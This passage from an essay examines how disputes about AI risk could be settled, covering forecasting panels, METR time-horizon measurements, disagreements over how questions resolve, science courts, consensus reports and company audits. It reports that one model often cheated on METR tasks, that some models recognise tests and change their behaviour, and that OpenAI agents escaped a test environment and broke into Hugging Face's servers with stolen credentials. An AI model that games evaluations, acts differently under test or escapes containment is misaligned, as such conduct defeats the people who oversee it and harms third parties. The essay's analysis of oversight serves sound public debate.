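One appealing way to settle a dispute about long-run risk is to rank forecasters by their accuracy on resolved questions and trust the most accurate. Before the results came in, this method seemed to favour sceptics of catastrophe, because superforecasters, who earned that title through their past accuracy, gave much lower estimates of the risk.

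The plan works only if accurate forecasters tend to estimate the risk differently from inaccurate ones. In the tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A ranking by accuracy therefore puts both worried and unworried people at the top, and the top quarter's estimate is much the same as the bottom quarter's.

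One possible reason is that 38 questions measure skill only roughly, especially when many concern rare events. A longer record might reveal a correlation. The participants were also quite similar in accuracy, which makes any link with their other opinions harder to detect.

The organisers found surprisingly high agreement between the people most and least concerned about AI risk on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both camps give an event a 20% chance, its happening favours neither view, even if forecasting skill could be measured perfectly. Scores can separate the camps only on questions where their forecasts differ, such as the 2023 project's question about self-replicating AI.

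The experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks do not settle the matter either, because someone who correctly predicts that AI will soon win a mathematics medal can still be wrong in predicting that it will then kill many people.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Many of the survey questions resolve within a year or two, so the panel can build a track record much faster than the tournament.

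The wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 included forecasts of METR's time horizon, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and has an AI agent attempt them all. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 80% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 80%. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent takes, which is usually much less time than a person needs.

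In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% horizon would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

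The public's median forecast was therefore already too low, and the other two almost certainly are too. Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025, and even that pace would bring the figure to almost seven hours by the end of December. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, which would bring it to about 12 hours.

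METR researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar mistake. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the best model at the time of the forecast had a horizon of about five hours, but by early March METR had measured about 12 hours for its successor. By then, Cotra already thought the forecast was "much too conservative".

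Another of the panel's forecasts proved wrong even sooner. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

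These results all agree with the tournament's, and they give people who expect slow progress on benchmarks good reason to revise their forecasts. Some panel members seem to be revising theirs. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them roughly halved in nine months without any organised debate. The survey can't show why, but watching AI improve may have persuaded the superforecasters more than the experts' arguments did in 2022.

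The next wave, in May and June 2026, covered disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

| Deadline | If AI progress is slow to 2030 | If AI progress is rapid to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
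| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These conditional forecasts help separate two kinds of disagreement. Two people who accept the right-hand column may still give different overall estimates because they disagree about the speed of progress, which they can check in 2030. If they disagree about the column itself, faster progress will not resolve that disagreement.

The same survey included events that could happen sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would come by 2031. The median expert also predicted that the FBI's annual figure for cybercrime losses would be $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. These forecasts can soon be compared with the FBI's figure,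 though higher losses could have causes other than AI.

The next wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, turned to AI's benefits. Forecasters thought rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy. Such questions let AI optimists build a track record on claims they care about.

### Disputes over resolution

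A forecast can settle an argument only if both sides accept the ruling on what happened. METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard this can be. The model often cheated, getting credit for tasks without properly doing them, and METR (2026) calculated its 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours |
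| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Given Cotra's forecast, the first figure would be surprisingly low and the second surprisingly high. A question that specified METR's standard method would have a definite answer, but someone who lost a bet on the first figure could fairly object that METR did not consider it robust.

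The measurement is uncertain even without cheating. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For the 3-hour-6-minute result from May, that gives a range of 1.3 to 7.1 hours, wide enough that any of the panel's median forecasts could be right or wrong. Questions about the rate of growth would therefore be safer than questions about a particular horizon length.

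Even the growth rate needs careful interpretation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

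Benchmarks also change before a question resolves. METR switched to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, corrected an error in its calculations in March, and began warning in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When it introduced the larger set, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results as evidence that models' abilities relevant to AI R&D are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that models did worse on tasks that call for judgement, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. An organiser who wrote a question about "METR's time horizon" in April would now have to decide which set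 of tasks the question refers to.

The programming benchmark has a similar weakness because its makers keep replacing the problems. GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving 5 of the 15 problems in one set. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved only one problem but had solved three different ones between them, so GPT-5.2 raised the number solved by at least one model only from three to five. The reader accepted the score but thought it exaggerated how far AI as a whole had advanced.

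Wording can decide how a forecasting question is resolved even when the facts are clear. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The institute ruled that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. The ruling follows the question's text, but many people who answered "yes" were probably thinking of this kind of government action.

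Some definitions rely on people's opinions. One of the tournament's questions depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The panel's question about general intelligence resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that it has arrived. These rules produce a clear answer, but forecasters who expect the judges to be wrong have to predict that mistake. Changing the definition can also shift the forecast by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

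People can also agree on a measurement and disagree about whether it was the right one. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses a general score of AI ability to estimate that the best 80% horizon on METR's scale was 26.7 hours by September 2026. Naam compares this with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their own internal work, which come to about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do, but acknowledges the objection that the general score may not be the ideal basis for the estimate. Forecasters who expect rapid progress could be right about self-contained tasks with automatic marking and wrong about ordinary research work, so a panel would need to ask about both.

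Organisers can prevent some of these disputes by specifying the version of the test, how to count cheating, and what happens if the evaluator withdraws the measure. They can also ask for forecasts under several definitions, which shows whether a forecaster is right about AI more broadly or only about one measure.

Even with more careful wording, many of the forecasts could not be checked for years. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030, and its questions about extinction run to 2100. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration.

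### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

Instead of waiting for outcomes, organisers can score people on how well they predict other people's forecasts, which can be checked at once. An organiser might randomly divide a mixed panel into two groups that can't communicate and pay each for predicting the other's median. If members believe the other group is careful and well informed, their best guess at its answer is usually their own best estimate of the truth, so they have a reason to think hard about a question that will not be resolved in their lifetimes.

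In the 2022 tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. This is weak evidence that the risks are low, because people whose views are close to the average may find the average easier to guess.

The Olympiad question shows the main weakness of this method. A person who knew that superforecasters would give AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal would have earned a perfect score for predicting that forecast. If they had given the same probability themselves, their Brier score on the actual outcome would have been about 0.95, close to the worst possible. Someone with good private reasons to expect the medal would have had to hide them to score well. Contributors to Community Notes have a similar incentive when they try to match a note's eventual outcome.

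The method also works badly between opposed camps. A sceptic can predict that the concerned group will say 25% without thinking that 25% is reasonable. That prediction tests whether the sceptic understands the other side, but it is not evidence about the risk.

Readers can also mistake predictions about opinions for predictions about the world. The panel once asked what share of its members would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, and the average expert answered 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected its report after a reader objected. An expert could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and equally certain that those members will be wrong.

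### AI forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of short-run questions, so they build up track records much faster than people do. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares their accuracy with that of a group of superforecasters from 2024. In early 2026 the superforecasters still led. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, they scored 0.40 on questions taken from prediction markets and the best AI scored 0.59 (lower is better). Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions. AI models have also improved a lot since early 2026.

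Superforecasters expected to lose their lead to AI systems by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Many of them doubted that losing it would mean much. The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, and the AI systems answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sport or share prices, where quick access to data helps. The benchmark also tests new systems every two weeks, which makes it more likely that one will beat the superforecasters by luck.

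An AI with an excellent record of forecasting benchmark scores or trial results could cheaply improve a panel's forecasts of them. On catastrophic risk, it would face the same difficulty as the participants in the 2022 tournament, whose accuracy over two or three years did not predict their views about 2100.

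## Who would issue a finding, and who would accept it

Someone has to run a panel or a joint test, obtain the evidence behind the disputed result, and publish a finding while it still matters. The losing side also needs a reason to accept it. The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz tried to design an institution that could do this for disputes about technology. No government set it up, and a similar body for AI would face many of the same obstacles.

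### The science court

In 1967 Kantrowitz, who ran an industrial research laboratory, published the idea that became known as the science court. He worried that officials who heard conflicting expert advice could not tell whether the experts disagreed about science or politics. He wanted to separate scientific questions from political and moral ones, keep judges and advocates apart, and publish the judges' conclusions. In 1976 a presidential advisory task force under Kantrowitz turned these principles into a procedure.

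Each side would have a case manager, an advocate who knew the science. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields who had taken no position, and either side could object to a candidate. The case managers would exchange lists of factual claims about the results, or expected results, of experiments and observations. Any claim that the other side accepted would become an agreed finding. If the other side challenged a claim, the case managers would try to agree on new wording. Only the claims still in dispute would go to a hearing, where the case managers would present evidence and cross-examine each other. The judges would then publish an opinion on each claim. They could say that nobody knew the answer and suggest research, but they could not recommend a policy.

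In a hearing on the Active Site trial, both sides would probably accept how many people in each group finished the core tasks. If one side challenged the claim that mid-2025 chatbots did not make novices five times as likely to finish, the judges could rule on it from the published data. They might rule "unknown" on the claim that most novices would have succeeded with a correct plan, and suggest a trial that gives everyone the plan. The rules would exclude the claim that such a model is too dangerous to release.

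In their adversarial collaboration, the rival consciousness theorists published separate interpretations of their results. A science court would add an outside opinion on which interpretation the evidence supported. Cross-examination might also bring out facts that only one side knew, but the court would not run new experiments.

Scientists and officials debated the plan at a conference in September 1976, but the federal government never held the trial run the task force had recommended. The closest attempt came soon afterwards in Minnesota, where farmers were protesting a high-voltage power line. Governor Rudy Perpich offered a science court on the line's health effects. The protesters also wanted to debate whether the line was needed, and the two sides never agreed on terms.

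The main objection to the plan is that facts and values cannot be cleanly separated, as the protesters' demand illustrates. Someone has to choose which facts to examine, and a ruling that the line was harmless would not have addressed a farmer's complaint that it was unnecessary. Values also affect how much evidence is enough. Kaur's two regulators feared different mistakes, so they would need different numbers of clean prompts before calling a model safe.

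Kantrowitz's rules deal with part of this objection. Judges can decide whether an effect was fivefold without deciding whether a twofold effect is tolerable, and each side can add its own claims to the list. But a two-sided hearing has no obvious place for a researcher on present harms who thinks both advocates are arguing about the wrong risk. Many people would also take a narrow ruling as a verdict on the technology, even if the judges explained the ruling's limits.

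### Agreed reports on AI

Several international groups now publish agreed findings on AI, without hearings or judges. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition has the backing of 29 national governments. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned that AI could escape human control, chairs the report. Independent experts write it, with advice from a panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers describe disagreements among experts in the text but do not publish votes or signed dissents. They also warn that pre-release tests do not reliably predict what a model will do in use, and that some models can recognise a test and change their behaviour.

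In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) considers the previous edition the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy. Its 96 experts chose sources by their own judgement of quality and did not limit themselves to peer-reviewed work. This lets such a report cover recent evaluations, most of which come out as company reports or preprints, but it also gives readers who distrust the experts less reason to trust their choice of sources.

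The 2026 Singapore Consensus came from a two-day meeting in May of more than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies, government institutes, universities and campaign groups. The organisers circulated a draft, revised it over several rounds of comments, and published the points on which they found broad agreement. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a sentence had everyone's support or only most people's, or which proposals somebody blocked.

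The document sets research priorities and leaves out policy, but it includes some definite statements about evaluations. Participants agreed that a model could behave worse than the worst behaviour a test finds, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability. They also noted that Apollo Research had declined to treat its tests of one Claude model as reliable evidence of alignment, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

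The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They must publish a yearly summary of existing research that does not prescribe policy, so they can assess what published evaluations show, but they do not run any. Bommasani warned that the panel's role might be at risk after remarks by President Trump at the United Nations in September 2025. If the United States ignores the panel, its findings will have little official standing in the country where many of the leading AI companies are based.

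The UN panel draws on the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has a more developed way of recording dissent. According to Bommasani, IPCC authors meet repeatedly to reach agreement through argument rather than by voting. Where they fail, their reports can set out alternative interpretations and attach dissenting comments from authors or reviewers. They also express uncertainty in standard terms, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very unlikely" for one of at most 10%.

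These terms could describe the results of the Active Site trial, but the labels would depend on the odds assumed beforehand. Someone who thought a fivefold effect and no effect equally likely before the trial should now give the fivefold effect a probability of about 3%, which is "very unlikely". In the same comparison with no effect, a twofold effect would fall to about 29%, or "unlikely", and a 40% improvement would remain "about as likely as not". The camps would dispute the even starting odds, but a panel could avoid that argument by publishing the likelihood ratios and letting readers apply them to their own odds.

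These groups' agreement about evaluations is mostly about their limits, as is the overlap between ethics and safety researchers. The Singapore group was also not representative of the camps. Its steering committee included Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who have all warned of catastrophe, and Chris Meserole, the head of an industry association, so a sceptic of catastrophe could reasonably ask how many sceptics took part.

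### A conference as the issuer

Bommasani thinks existing bodies gather evidence well but do not form a scientific consensus, and wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to do this. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, so a consensus process there could include far more researchers than a committee could. Bommasani considers the government summits on AI too political for this. At the first, in 2023, the American vice president spoke about threats to humanity, and at the third, in 2025, her successor said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

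NeurIPS has its own independence problem, since it depends heavily on industry funding and many of its attendees and leaders work for AI companies. Bommasani acknowledges this and proposes to manage it much as the conference manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. Those rules can keep an employee from judging a colleague's work, but they would do less about an assumption that most of the field shares. The pathogen claim also raises a problem of expertise, because people who build language models have no special knowledge of whether a benchmark score predicts success in the laboratory. A NeurIPS process could produce a credible finding on whether someone ran a test properly, but it would need virologists for the next steps.

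### A shared record of test results

All these bodies need to know how a test was run, but companies often don't publish enough detail. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gathers published results into standard records. Each record links a score to the exact part of the benchmark it came from, shows who reported it, lists missing details, and flags cases where organisations got different scores. The system assigns no grades, and readers can choose between a technical view and a plain-language summary.

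Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. Some of those gaps could be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't adjust for the number of questions in a benchmark. The share with gaps that large is also much lower, at 7.2%, among all pairs with more than one reporter. Even so, a panel relying on a published score would often have no second result to compare it with.

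Missing details make the tests harder to rerun. About 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting, such as the limit on answer length. Where developers and outsiders had both reported results for the same model and benchmark, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of these settings on average and developers none. The cards also have a field for a link to a preregistration, the plan researchers file before a study, but its completion rate was 0.0%. Hardly anyone who disputes these scores can therefore check them against a published prediction of what they would mean.

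The cards can help establish whether the model got its score under fair conditions, which is the first step of the pathogen claim. They would also be a convenient place for opposing readers to write down what they think the score shows, next to the evidence in dispute.

### Access to the people who know

Some disputes depend on evidence that only the AI company has. Participants in the Singapore meeting described a way for outsiders to test a model without being able to copy it, and without the company being able to see the exact tests. This works for questions that a test can answer. Investigating an incident also requires internal records and conversations with staff, and a recent dispute at OpenAI shows how fragile that access can be.

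In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. The company brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

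OpenAI said there had been a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details of the violations. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a joint letter, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

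The public evidence does not show which account is right, and both could be partly true, since an employee can have permission to talk to an outside evaluator and still share something the company had a legitimate reason to protect. METR had published its report before the dismissals, so the episode is not evidence that OpenAI suppressed that finding. The larger risk is to the next investigation, because staff who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. The researchers also fear that the company's messages about their dismissal have discouraged open disagreement on safety.

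A written agreement before an investigation could reduce this risk by naming the staff who may speak to the evaluator, describing the material they may share, and appointing someone outside the company to rule on disputed disclosures. Otherwise the company under investigation decides afterwards whether its employees said too much.

### Who hires the auditor

The White House is relying on voluntary commitments for outside scrutiny. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the administration announced the first deadlines. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to "hire an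 external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. They must have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the accord was meant to give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as intended. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), he described several layers of oversight, from internal risk reviews to outside auditors whose reports the boards would review independently. He called the accord a start that the whole industry could agree to. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline.

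A competent auditor with good access could learn a great deal that outsiders can't. But each company will hire its own auditor, and none of the five commitments with deadlines requires the company to publish the auditor's findings. A board could act on a private report, but the report could not settle a public dispute, because people who doubt the company would have only its word for what the auditor concluded.

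The 2001 protocol for adversarial collaboration lets the arbiter publish even if one side stops cooperating, and an auditor would need a similar right. The companies could also let critics nominate some of the auditors, or could at least publish the questions the auditors will examine. A company that made these changes would give up some control over its reputation, but a favourable finding would be much more persuasive.

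### How long a finding takes

A finding about one model loses value quickly when its successor is much stronger. METR's longest measured time horizon more than doubled in about two months in early 2026. The table compares that interval with how long various procedures have taken.

| Procedure | Time taken |
|---|---|
| METR's report on the Hugging Face incident | Less than two months after OpenAI's disclosure |
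| Adversarial collaboration on AI risk, 2023 | Eight weeks of discussion |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | About two months from meeting to publication |
| Delphi study with three rounds | Three to four months |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | "Many months", according to Bommasani |
| IPCC assessment | About five years |
| Adversarial collaboration on consciousness | Seven years from planning to publication |

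Community Notes is far quicker, with a typical published note appearing within a day of the post, but it does not run new tests.

The time available before a release is shorter still. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order President Trump signed in June 2026 asks for a month of access to advanced models before companies release them. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. The order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Ninety days might have been enough for a short Delphi study, but a month is too short for any procedure in the table if its organisers start from scratch.

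Some findings go out of date more slowly. A good answer to whether high scores on written virology questions predict success in a laboratory could remain useful for several generations of models. An IPCC-style assessment suits general questions like this, although a five-year cycle would be too slow even for most of them.

Opponents can do the slow work for decisions about a particular model before that model exists. They can choose a test, appoint people to supervise it, and write down what each range of scores would mean. Evaluators would then only have to run the test on the new model and look up the agreed meaning. The pathogen claim would need a quicker test than the Active Site trial, in which novices spent eight weeks in the laboratory. Researchers could repeat that trial periodically to check whether the quicker test still predicts what novices can do, and the camps could agree in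 advance to stop relying on the quicker test if it doesn't.
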